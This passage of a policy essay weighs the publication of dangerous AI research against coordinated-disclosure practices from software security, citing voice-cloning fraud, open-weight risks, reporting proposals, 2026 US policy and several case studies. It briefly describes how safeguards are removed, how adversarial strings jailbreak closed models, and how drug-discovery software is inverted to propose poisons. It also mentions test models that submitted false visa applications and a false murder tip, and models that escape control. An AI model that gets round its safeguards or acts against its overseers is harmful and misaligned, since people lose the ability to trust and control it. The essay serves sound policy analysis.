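These are almost certainly undercounts. The FBI counts a case as AI-related only if the victim mentions AI, and a victim who was completely fooled may not know that AI was involved. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) cites a report that criminals cloned an executive's voice and stole $35 million from a Japanese company. That is more than all the AI-related business email losses the FBI recorded for 2025, so a few unrecognised cases could raise the total a great deal.

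Nobody can tell from these figures how much of the fraud depended on published research, since criminals can also use commercial cloning services. But published tools do seem good enough for fraud. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) tested open-source cloning systems, trained on Mandarin speakers, against commercial products that verify people by their voices. The products gave only partial protection. Detectors of artificial speech also generalised poorly to kinds of synthesis they had not been trained on. Shevlane and Dafoe had worried about attackers who train against a particular detector, but an attacker may only need to switch to a newer cloning method.

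Their doubts about using detectors in practice have also held up fairly well. *SENTRY* (2026) proposes a detector for telephone networks, and describes current defences as analysing recordings afterwards, whereas a useful system would have to decide in the first seconds of a call. The detector uses only simple operations, such as additions and comparisons, so that it can run on basic hardware inside the network. That could make the computing cheaper, but somebody would still have to monitor the calls. Training data are another difficulty. *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025) recommends that developers of detectors for telephone banking use fake speech that has been through an actual telephone call, because standard datasets are unrealistic.

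People aren't a reliable substitute for detectors. In a study cited in *SENTRY*, listeners identified AI-generated callers correctly only about 70% of the time, and frequent users of AI tools did no better than people who had never used them. Some banks have added to the problem by using voices as passwords. According to *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025), security testers have got past banks' voice checks with easily available cloning tools. When these systems lock out a genuine customer, the bank usually goes back to PINs, security questions or a conversation with an employee, the methods that voice checks were supposed to replace.

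Current defences mostly involve changing procedures. Huffman (2026), in *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*, tells consumers that placing a call themselves can protect their money. SecureWorld recommends that companies confirm large transfers through a separate channel and warns that even calling back a "known" number is no longer reliable.

Defenders can also try to stop fraudulent transfers. PPC Land reports that in 2025 an FBI team that works with banks tried to freeze $1.16 billion in fraudulent transfers of all kinds and froze 58% of it. Historically, most of the team's cases were business email compromise, a kind of fraud in which criminals now use cloned voices of executives.

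This partly answers Shevlane and Dafoe. People can keep trusting familiar voices in most conversations if they check before sending large sums, and a bank can change its rules for all its customers at once. But banks didn't need a published voice-cloning method to learn how to freeze a transfer. Protections like these can make AI misuse less harmful without making publication any more useful to defenders.

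### From research papers to model weights

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote mostly about research papers and treated weights as one of several things researchers might release. Seger and colleagues applied the same five factors to open-weight models, focusing on highly capable ones that developers were likely to build soon.

Attackers who have a model's weights can skip most of the work, because the model is already trained. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest version of Llama 2, an open-weight language model from Meta, cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train. Getting an answer to a 750-word prompt cost between 0.2 and 6 cents, so an attacker might easily afford to use such a model without being able to afford to train one.

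Developers' safeguards are also easier to remove once the weights are public. Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could switch off its safety filter by deleting one line of code. Open weights can expose other models to attack, too. Researchers used two open models to find strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests, and the same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

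Seger and colleagues expected fixes to AI models to be slow and incomplete, because developers often don't understand why a model misbehaves. They also expected some users to refuse the fixes. A software patch usually benefits the person who installs it, but a safety update often removes one of the model's abilities, and someone who wants that ability has a reason to keep the old version.

Seger and colleagues concluded that opening AI models favours attackers more than opening software does, though they called this tentative too. They recommended that developers keep the weights of some highly capable models private, at least at first. They also credited Shevlane and Dafoe with predicting that the balance will probably shift towards attackers as models become more capable. Shevlane and Dafoe's 2020 paper compares AI research with software flaws but doesn't make that prediction, so the prediction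 depends on Seger and colleagues' own reasons.

Those reasons are decent, but more capable models help defenders as well. Defenders can run open models on their own computers to look for vulnerabilities and respond to attacks, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. They also point out that the largest open models now take substantial computing power and expertise to run and modify, so they expect the risk of misuse to be concentrated among well-resourced attackers. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the Goldilocks zone has moved up, though it may come down again as computing gets cheaper.

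### More dangerous than what?

Critics replied that this work often didn't compare the risk from open models with the risk that already existed. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued for assessing marginal risk, the amount that an open model adds to the risk from closed models and older technology. A chatbot's explanation of something about a virus may sound alarming but add little danger if anyone can read the same thing on Wikipedia.

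To measure marginal risk, they proposed six steps, which they adapted from threat modelling in computer security:

1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Estimate how much of this harm happens already without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt.
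6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues then chose seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, such as voice-cloning scams, and found six of them incomplete. For example, Seger and colleagues discussed cyberattacks but gave no evidence that open models had contributed to actual incidents by helping people write malware. They also did not compare open models with internet searches or jailbroken closed models. Kapoor and colleagues said such gaps did not make a study wrong, only insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk.

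Kapoor and colleagues' results did not always favour openness. They thought open models added little risk for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, since attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. This assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that improvements in the models would not change the balance dramatically. Models have improved enormously since early 2024, so that judgement needs rechecking. But they found considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but an open image model could be trained to depict a particular person, and anyone could then use the adapted version without much skill. Some of these models run on a phone, and developers can't recall them.

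The demand for evidence is reasonable, and it exposes a real weakness in the case against publication, since Shevlane and Dafoe offered a list of factors and some examples but no measurements. Measurements won't resolve one disagreement, though. Kapoor and colleagues compare a model with what is already available, while Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers not to excuse a publication by saying it adds only a little to the existing literature.

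Suppose ten laboratories each release a voice-cloning model slightly better than the one before. Each can truthfully say that its model adds almost nothing, but the tenth may need only three seconds of speech, while the first needed an hour. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" problem, in which many small increases in risk eventually add up to an unacceptable risk.

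Ignoring existing technology altogether would also be a mistake. A researcher who withholds a cloning method no better than a dozen others that anyone can download protects nobody. It seems sensible to count what is already public when estimating how much a release will help attackers, and to judge the direction of the research separately. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly advise researchers to consider the family of methods a paper is likely to lead to. One objection to OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 was that the model's text was hard to steer and so less useful for propaganda, but other researchers began to fix that within months.

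Tse and colleagues weigh the benefits of openness against the marginal risk of releasing a model, but they also set "red lines", outcomes they consider unacceptable. They want safety tests to trigger concern at a lower level of capability for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer can't monitor or withdraw a model whose weights are public. They also take society's resilience into account. On that approach, a new voice-cloning model would be less worrying in a country where banks delay suspicious transfers than in one where a phone call is enough to move money.

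## The case for borrowing the procedures without the presumption of publication

Somebody who agrees with Shevlane and Dafoe that publishing AI research often helps attackers still has to decide what to do after discovering something dangerous. Telling nobody is rarely a good choice, because other people may discover the same thing. Security researchers have worked out whom to tell, what a useful report contains, who mediates a dispute and how the finder can avoid a lawsuit. Much of this could be useful even for findings that should stay secret for years.

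But these habits partly depend on publication. Schneier thought vendors dealt with private reports because they expected the flaw to become public anyway. A procedure without that expectation needs another way to make recipients act.

Three proposals adapt the security procedures to AI. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, by Sven Cattell, Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, sets out a process for reporting models that misbehave. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard reports, legal protection and shared coordination for people who test other companies' models. Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities, a design from June 2024, covers abilities that could seriously threaten public safety, many of which are also useful for defence.

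| | Coordinated Flaw Disclosure | Longpre and colleagues | Dual-use capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people report | Behaviour outside a model's stated purpose and limits | Security, safety and trustworthiness flaws | Abilities that seriously threaten public safety or security |
| Who reports | Any user | Mainly outside researchers | Developers, hired testers, outside researchers, government testers |
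| Who hears first | The vendor | The provider and a coordination centre | A government office |
| When the public learns | After the vendor has had time to respond, with no fixed deadline | After a delay, which the centre sets for sensitive flaws | After defenders have had time to prepare, with no fixed deadline |

### A wider definition of a flaw

The CVE system counts a problem as a vulnerability only if someone can exploit it to damage a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A hiring model that ranks women below equally qualified men might not count, since it leaks nothing and never crashes. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee therefore define a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the model's intent and scope.

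The vendor states the model's intent and scope in a model card, a document that describes a model and its uses. The intent covers what the model is for, with measurements where possible. The scope excludes known problems that the vendor can't or won't fix in the next year. For example, one vendor might promise that its image generator makes pictures that are safe for children and free of demographic bias. Another might release a language model for developers to build on and state that it has no protections. Offensive output could then be a flaw in the first product but not in the second.

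A user who thinks a model's behaviour violates its model card sends the vendor sample inputs and outputs and explains which promises in the card the outputs contradict. The vendor checks that the samples support the report, then decides whether the behaviour violates the card. If the vendor rejects the report, the user can appeal to a panel of independent adjudicators.

In software, a researcher in this position can usually only go public. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee think this works badly for AI, because people expect models to make some mistakes, and a few selected mistakes can make a good model look terrible. Suppose a model card says that half the doctors in an image generator's pictures will be women, and a user submits twenty pictures of male doctors. The pictures are very strong evidence against the claim if they were the first twenty she generated, since the chance of that would be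 about one in a million if the claim were true, but they prove almost nothing if she picked them out of several hundred.

The vendor may have data that would settle the question but contain trade secrets. The panel could examine the data privately and, if it found nothing to refute the report, recognise the flaw over the vendor's objection. The system would then keep the user's samples and rerun them on later versions. Vendors often change online models without users noticing, so a flaw can disappear before anyone confirms it, or come back after a repair.

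One weakness is that the vendor writes the card, so a company that wanted few complaints could promise very little in it. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee partly address this with a "common use" clause. Once enough people use a model for some purpose, such as asking medical questions, that use is in scope even if the vendor never advertised it. But they don't say how many people are enough.

The design also cannot force a vendor to take part or obey the panel. It assumes that vendors want to hear about flaws before anybody exploits them. They probably do when a flaw is embarrassing and easy to fix, but less so when fixing a bias would require retraining the whole model. The threat of publicity would still be useful in the second case. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* itself approvingly cites researchers who told OpenAI how to extract ChatGPT's training data and published 90 days later.

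### One report, many recipients

An outside researcher may not know which companies a flaw affects. A jailbreak for one chatbot often works on others, and companies build models into products without telling the public which model is inside. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel say that many researchers report what they find to a single developer or to nobody.

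The proposed remedy starts with a standard form. The researcher identifies the system, gives the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policy it violates. For a bad output, she also reports how often it appears in response to relevant prompts. Tags help recipients decide what to fix first and recognise flaws that may affect several models.

A new Disclosure Coordination Center would send the form to everyone who might need it. These recipients could include the model's developer, suppliers of its training data, websites that host it, makers of apps that use it, and government agencies. The public would learn about the flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the Center would set the length of the delay and handle requests to extend it. Software coordinators mostly help with difficult cases, but the Center would take ordinary ones too.

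The drawback is that more people know the secret. If six companies receive a report of the same jailbreak, a leak at any one of them exposes the other five. Longpre and Appel acknowledge that when a flaw affects several systems, reporting it before a fix is riskier. They would have the Center manage that risk, so the Center would need good security and the authority to refuse a slow company another extension.

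Researchers also need legal protection. Many companies' terms of service forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", but measuring how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice may require sending it thousands of automated questions. Researchers who gather more careful evidence are therefore more likely to break the terms.

Longpre and colleagues want AI companies to offer the safe harbour that some software vendors already offer. A company would publish rules for testing its systems and promise not to take legal action unless it had evidence that a researcher had broken them. It would also let people report anonymously, and accept reports about safety and trustworthiness as well as security. When they wrote, companies whose bug bounties covered AI often accepted only security reports.

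The proposal has 34 authors from 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and several universities, so its support extends beyond researchers who want access. The organisations also include HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which sell reporting platforms, and Longpre and Appel recommend these companies' platforms over a plain email address. The recommendation may well be right, but the companies would benefit from it.

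A company's promise binds only that company, so a researcher who tests five chatbots needs five promises. A company also cannot protect her from criminal law; only a government can. Someone who gets a model to work out nuclear secrets might violate the US Atomic Energy Act, although it is unclear how courts would treat secrets that came from a model. A chemist who makes an illegal drug to test whether a model can really design one has committed a crime.

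### A clearinghouse in place of a vendor

A dangerous capability may be what the developer was trying to build. If a model becomes very good at finding software vulnerabilities, the developer can restrict access to it, but can't repair every program the model could attack. Other people have to make those repairs, and they need to know the model exists.

Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities gives this job to three groups:

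- **Finders** discover the capability. They may work for the developer, for a testing company it has hired, or for a government, or they may be independent researchers.
- **The coordinator** is a central office, preferably in the US government, that receives the reports, judges their importance and passes them on.
- **Defenders** can reduce the harm. They include government agencies, AI companies, the companies that rent out computing power, and suppliers of made-to-order DNA.

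Defenders would belong to a standing working group for each kind of risk, so the coordinator could alert a whole group at once. For example, the Department of Energy's nuclear security agency might lead the group on nuclear weapons. The designers estimated that a coordinating office with 15 staff could handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year for about $8 million. They wanted Congress to require developers to report, with time limits and penalties.

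These penalties would replace the threat of publicity, but they would put pressure on the developer who sends the report, whereas a disclosure deadline in software puts pressure on the vendor who receives it and has to act on it. The design has no equivalent of CERT/CC's 45-day rule, so if the developer reported promptly and the responsible agency did nothing for a year, nobody would face a penalty and the public might never know.

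Governments also carry out cyberattacks, so an intelligence agency that learns of a model's hacking ability may want to use it. The designers suggest that the United States could reassure other countries that it doesn't intend to turn a reported capability into a weapon, but those countries would have reason to doubt this while the reports stayed secret.

Companies would also need to know what to report. The designers took their definition from an executive order by President Biden, which covered models that perform well at tasks posing "a serious risk" to security, the economy or public health. Many of the experts they interviewed independently complained that such definitions were too vague. A company that fears punishment may report everything and overwhelm the office, while another may decide that its model falls just below the threshold.

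The designers recommended adapting a scheme from software security that labels vulnerabilities by what people should do about them, such as "track", "attend" or "act". This would help a coordinator decide what to read first. But they admitted that one person might call a capability "high" risk if it could cause ten deaths, while another might reserve the term for a thousand or more. The labels are only useful once people agree on such numbers.

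Even with a clear definition, finders have reasons to keep quiet. Companies worry about harming their reputations, trade secrets leaking from government offices, and breaking antitrust law by sharing test results with competitors. Employees and hired testers have often signed nondisclosure agreements, and in 2024 they had no special protection if they spoke out. The design would protect whistleblowers and exempt trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests.

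The central office would be an attractive target for spies, since its files would show which companies had the most dangerous models. The designers wanted to keep the most useful technical details out of the files. A report would describe the test results, the safeguards and the computing power used in training, but not the model's architecture, training data or training methods. A thief could learn what a model does without learning how to build one. This is a sensible precaution, though a rival government might still use even a bare result to decide where to spend its money or which company to steal from.

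### A hacking model and a biology tool

The designers worked through two imaginary cases. In the first, a company tests a model partway through training and finds that it has become much better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, who passes the report to CISA. CISA confirms the result and alerts the National Security Council, which advises the president. Meanwhile, the company tightens security around the model and restricts its use.

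Government agencies then use the model to look for vulnerabilities in power stations, water systems and other infrastructure, so that operators can patch them. A year later a hostile country has a similar model, but its attacks achieve very little.

This case favours the proposal, because defenders can use the same ability as attackers to find holes, and software vendors already know how to write and distribute patches. But protection still depends on operators installing those patches quickly. Culp complained in 2001 that few customers had installed the patches that would have stopped that year's worms, though some had been available for a year. A year's warning might therefore protect much less than the story suggests.

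In the second case, a developer improves a tool that designs biological molecules. Academic researchers test the new version before release and find that it could help someone design dangerous viruses. It might also help them get past the checks DNA suppliers use to spot suspicious orders. Other developers could have a similar tool within 6 to 12 months.

The researchers tell the developer. The developer tells the coordinator if the law requires it, and if the developer fails to, the researchers can do so themselves. The health or defence department takes charge, and a government laboratory checks whether the danger is real. Officials may ask the developer to limit the tool to people at recognised institutions who have a good reason to use it. Over the longer term, DNA suppliers improve their checks, and other scientists try to use the tool to develop vaccines.

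In the first case, secrecy can end once operators have patched the vulnerability, because publishing it then does much less harm. The biology case has no comparable point. Suppliers' checks improve gradually, a vaccine may protect against only some viruses, and someone can always argue for another six months of silence. The academics who made the discovery would presumably want to publish eventually, but the design doesn't determine when they could.

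The case also depends heavily on the new version being unreleased. The designers' summary describes the tool as open-source, and if anyone could already download the dangerous version, a request to check users' credentials would achieve little. The designers acknowledge that defenders need attackers either to be unaware of the capability or to be unable to access it. If the tool is fully open, defenders can rely only on attackers being unaware, which could change whenever somebody else runs the same test.

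For some capabilities, it is unclear what the recipients would do. No US agency was clearly responsible for models that deceive people or act independently of human control, so the coordinator would keep such cases until it found someone better placed to handle them. The designers expected the developer to be the most important defender if a model escaped control. But the developer would often be the finder too, so it would already know about the problem. The report would mainly help officials check that the developer was responding, and warn other companies that might be about to build something similar.

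### The American reporting rule and its successors

When the designers wrote in 2024, US companies already had to report some capabilities. Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of the most powerful models to send safety test results to the Commerce Department. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) covered the start of the rule in January 2024.

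The designers doubted that this arrangement would last. The government had previously used this section of the law only for limited surveys of the defence industry, so a permanent reporting system might not survive in court. They also thought the Commerce office that collected the reports was badly placed to share them with other agencies. They wanted Congress to pass a stronger law, but the rule's weakness turned out to be political, and President Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his new administration, as Mondaq recounts.

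Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, revived part of the idea but made it voluntary. According to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order asks developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them. It also calls for a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that developers may work with the government to choose trusted partners for early access, partly to protect critical infrastructure. This is fairly close to the hacking case, though developers can decline to take part. According to Tech Policy Press, the order also expressly rules out creating a compulsory licensing system.

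Outsiders can see little of how this works. Agencies had until 1 August to design the framework, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). Later that month, *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House was not releasing the framework publicly. The government also tests some models under voluntary agreements with their developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the testing. A researcher who finds a dangerous capability therefore can't look up whether the government would consider it dangerous.

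The tone changed in October 2026, after Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website, and police in Philadelphia said they had received another false submission from an Anthropic model, a murder tip. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, responded that companies must report such incidents immediately and repair the damage. It called this "not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*) but did not say what would happen to a company that refused.

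The task force held its first official meeting the following week. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that Emil Michael, one of the task force's leaders, would build a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The attendees did not discuss any new laws or rules.

The October demand covers incidents, which are things a model has already done, while the 2024 rule covers capabilities, which are things a model could do. The task force wanted Anthropic to tell the public at once. That is reasonable for a false visa application, because attackers learn very little from the news, but it would be a poor rule for a newly discovered way to attack power stations. If a company finds such an ability in a test and nobody has yet misused it, there may be no incident to report.

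State laws fill part of the gap. The laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on the most powerful models all include incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A U.S. House bill of 25 June would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

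By early December three more ambitious bills were under discussion. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced models, with power to block dangerous ones. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, despite the June order's language about licensing.

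The task force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. These auditors could become the kind of finders the 2024 design was meant for, and might spot a dangerous capability before release. But the developer would be paying them, so it matters a lot whether they can report what they find to the government without the developer's permission.

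## Who can act on a warning: flaws with a vendor and capabilities without one

Coordinated disclosure requires that the finder can tell someone who is able to remove the flaw, as the researcher in the dental example could. If nobody could remove it, her silence would only delay attackers from learning of it. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that AI researchers usually have such a person to tell.

### Four levels of flaw, and a step above them

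Some software flaws also lack a good recipient for a warning. Spring and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a flaw can occur, from the settings of one computer to a mathematical procedure that thousands of products share. A capability advance belongs one level above these.

| Level | Example | Who can remove the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | A clinic's server lets anyone overwrite its programs | The clinic's administrator |
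| Implementation | The X-ray program mishandles a damaged image | The vendor, and then each clinic |
| Protocol | The Bluetooth standard contains a mistake | The standards body, and then every maker of Bluetooth devices |
| Algorithm | Two files can have the same MD5 fingerprint | Everyone who builds or runs something that uses MD5 |
| Capability advance | A new method clones voices well | Nobody, because the method has no fault |

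MD5 is a hash function, a procedure that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Programs use these fingerprints to check that nobody has altered a file. The check works only if an attacker can't make two different files with the same fingerprint. Otherwise, the attacker could get a trusted company to sign a harmless file and then attach the signature to a harmful one. By 2008, such attacks on MD5 were practical.

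Someone who discovered this weakness could report it to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which had published the MD5 specification. The CVE system treats a standards body as the vendor in such cases. But the task force couldn't patch MD5 the way a company patches an X-ray program. It could tell people to switch to a better hash function, but the makers of browsers, backup programs and everything else that used MD5 had to replace it themselves.

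MD5 at least had a specification with a publisher, but gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, has no such specification. It adjusts the network's weights a little at a time to reduce errors, and the basic version for neural networks dates from the late 1980s. CERT/CC published a warning that attackers can craft inputs to make classifiers trained this way give wrong answers. Spring and colleagues considered whether the scientists who wrote the original papers might count as the vendor, but thought them a poor fit.

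The finder of such a flaw can't easily warn users directly, either, since no public list shows which products use which learning algorithms. Spring and colleagues described the custom among researchers who attack machine-learning systems as "zero notification", meaning that the researchers publish without warning anyone first. They probably do this partly because they have nobody to notify, although it looks careless by the standards of software security.

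A trained model is easier to identify than an algorithm, but its maker may still not be the one who can act on a warning. In one experiment, researchers printed a pattern on a T-shirt that hid the wearer from two popular systems for detecting people in video. Nobody knew how to retrain the models to resist every such pattern. Spring and colleagues suggested that a camera's operator might switch to infrared, where a deceptive pattern is harder to make, or require people to wear a uniform. Each operator would have to make these changes separately.

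Spring and colleagues cited OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 as an attempt at coordinated disclosure, but it is hard to say who the vendor was for a capability advance like this. The model worked, and the newspapers, website moderators and readers who needed to prepare for it couldn't issue a patch.

The levels suggest that software flaws and capability advances differ in degree. Five recent findings, only some of them about AI misuse, give a better idea of why the degree matters.

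### A signature scheme that its designers could withdraw

HAWK was a method for signing digital messages so that a recipient can check who sent them. An international team designed it to withstand attacks by quantum computers. In May 2026, the US standards agency NIST named it one of nine candidates for the third round of a competition for new signature standards (NIST, 2026).

HAWK relied on a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with many dimensions. Its designers started with a very orderly lattice and disguised it, and an attacker had to undo the disguise. Two cryptographers, Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, had shown that an extra symmetry in the lattice would let an attacker solve a problem roughly half the size, but they didn't have such a symmetry for HAWK. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found one in about 60 hours, working with a researcher who didn't specialize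 in lattices.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the expected work of breaking a small test version of HAWK fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The versions meant for real use remained impractical to break, though they were much weaker than their designers had thought.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and shared advance copies of its paper with the US government and industry partners. On 28 July it published the full paper with working code and announced the attack on NIST's public mailing list. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, about 17 hours after the announcement by Qtonic Quantum's (2026) count. Qtonic Quantum cautioned that this was not the time the designers took to evaluate the attack. They could have repaired HAWK by doubling its parameters, but they said this would leave it uncompetitive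 (The Hacker News, 2026).

This closely resembles a software disclosure, although the flaw was in an algorithm. The finder told a small team with full authority over the design, the team confirmed the problem, and the public got the details. But HAWK was only a candidate and no working system depended on it, so a criminal who learned of the weakness in June would have had nothing to attack. The weeks of secrecy mainly gave the designers time to check the mathematics.

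On 25 June, another group of cryptographers posted a paper arguing that an attack on HAWK could run in polynomial time, though they said they had not yet tested their assumptions experimentally. Such an attack would have been far more damaging than Anthropic's result. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) describes programming the attack with the help of AI models over about two days. When he doubled the size of the problem, a number that governs the attack's chance of success grew about 360-fold, much too fast for the claim to hold. He published this finding on 5 July. Open publication worked well here because it let an outsider find the mistake and no user was at risk in the meantime.

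The weakness might not have stayed secret for long anyway. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that a human reached similar results later in the week of Anthropic's announcement. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said three or four earlier attacks had come very close.

Anthropic raised the harder question of what researchers should do if a model breaks a cipher that people already use. It had also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the encryption standard that NIST adopted in 2001, though the attack was still far from practical. If someone broke the full version, NIST could withdraw AES as fast as the designers withdrew HAWK, but this would not change the encryption already in people's phones. AES and HAWK both have an obvious organisation to warn, but many more people would have to act after a warning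 about AES.

### DNA suppliers as a substitute vendor

Laboratories that need a particular piece of DNA usually order it from a company. Many of these companies compare each order with lists of dangerous sequences before making the DNA. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wondered whether someone could evade this check by using AI protein-design tools to produce a harmful protein with an unfamiliar sequence.

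Horvitz and two colleagues used AI to generate altered versions of one known toxin and sent the sequences to four DNA companies. Almost all of the sequences passed the companies' screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. At a workshop that October, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council read their paper and advised them not to distribute it.

Horvitz and his colleagues went to the DNA suppliers and the makers of screening software rather than the makers of the design tools, who would seem to be the vendors if this were treated as a software flaw. The tools were working as intended, several were open-source, and scientists use them to develop medicines. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues call DNA synthesis "a key choke point" because it is where a design on a computer becomes a physical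 thing.

The suppliers had not created the danger, but they could block it on other people's behalf, so they can be called substitute vendors. They also behaved better than many real vendors did in the 1990s. Nobody had to threaten them with publication, and employees of two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, were among the researchers, along with people from organisations that build screening tools.

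A larger test of several screening tools followed. Some tools already caught the redesigned sequences reliably, while others did not. The toolmakers wrote patches, and the average detection rate rose to 97% for the sequences that seemed most likely to still work. The researchers judged that likelihood with computer measurements and did not make the proteins to check.

Microsoft says the team delayed public disclosure until the protections were in place and widely adopted. The paper appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025, about two years after the workshop, whereas CERT/CC would ordinarily have published after 45 days.

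The researchers then had trouble deciding how much to publish. *Science* rejected their first version because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce, The Tech reports. Horvitz wasn't surprised, because a description detailed enough for other scientists would also have been detailed enough for an attacker. The solution was tiered access, which *Science* had not used before. The researchers run it with the nonprofit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. Anyone can read the article, but people have to apply for the sensitive data and methods, and how much they get depends on who they are.

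Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* calls the finding the first biological "zero day". The term fits how the team handled the finding better than it fits the finding itself, because the problem came from better protein design, which had no defect and is still improving.

### Toxic molecules without a comparable chokepoint

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by the chemists Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins and two colleagues, describes a similar problem. Urbina and Ekins worked for a small American company that used AI to look for new medicines. Its software normally penalised molecules it predicted were likely to be poisonous. As an experiment, they set it to favour them instead. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons, though the researchers did not make any of them.

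Weapons control specialists heard about the result first, at a conference run by a Swiss government laboratory that had asked the company to speak about misuse of its technology. The chemists then published a short article that described the result in general terms and withheld details that would have made it easier to repeat.

The chemists could have told other drug companies, but those companies' software wasn't broken either. The ability to recognise a poison is part of what makes such software useful, and much of the data behind it was already public. There was also no good equivalent of the DNA suppliers. The chemists pointed out that hundreds of companies around the world make chemicals to order, with few checks on new and extremely toxic ones.

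The article mainly served to alert people, which didn't require the details. A government official who learns that ordinary drug-discovery software can do this has most of what he needs to start thinking about regulation. A real drawback is that a chemist with bad intentions learns it too. Withholding the details probably slowed him down, though it's hard to say by how much, since he would still have to make the substance.

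DNA synthesis and chemical synthesis are both services that turn a design into a substance, so companies selling either could be in a position to stop an attack. The DNA companies already had screening software, lists of dangerous sequences and an industry consortium before Horvitz contacted them. Chemical manufacturers had much less of this. A supplier's ability to stop an attack depends partly on such safeguards, so someone who finds a dangerous capability before they exist may have no one useful to warn.

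### An estimate with the details removed

In March 2026 Google researchers announced that a quantum computer could break elliptic-curve cryptography with much less equipment than experts had thought. This kind of encryption protects Bitcoin and many other systems. A bitcoin owner authorises payments with a secret number called the private key. Other people can see a related public key, but an ordinary computer would take far too long to work out the private key from it. A large enough quantum computer could do it quickly.

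No such computer exists yet. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated that one would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. That is nearly 20 times fewer than the previous estimate. A computer of this kind might find a key in about nine minutes. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief could sometimes redirect the money before the payment is recorded.

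The Google team would previously have published its circuits, the exact sequences of operations the computer would perform. This time it withheld them and published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. The team wrote a program that checks a secret circuit's answers on 9,000 random inputs. The circuit's own data determined these inputs, so the team could not pick easy ones. The proof showed that a circuit of the stated size had passed the test.

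Babbush and colleagues invoked CERT/CC's exception for hard-to-fix flaws, arguing that those in elliptic-curve cryptography certainly qualify. This is a fair reading of the rule, but the exception was written for flaws that somebody will eventually fix.

Bitcoin is a difficult case even by that standard. Programmers can add new forms of cryptography that should resist quantum computers, but no company owns Bitcoin, and its users have to reach broad agreement before the system changes. Each owner then has to move their coins to the new protection, which many can't do because they have died or lost their keys. Babbush and colleagues estimate that there are up to 2.3 million vulnerable dormant coins, worth tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Since nobody can patch these coins, the remaining choices are to destroy them by common agreement, regulate their recovery like sunken treasure, or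 leave them for whoever takes them first.

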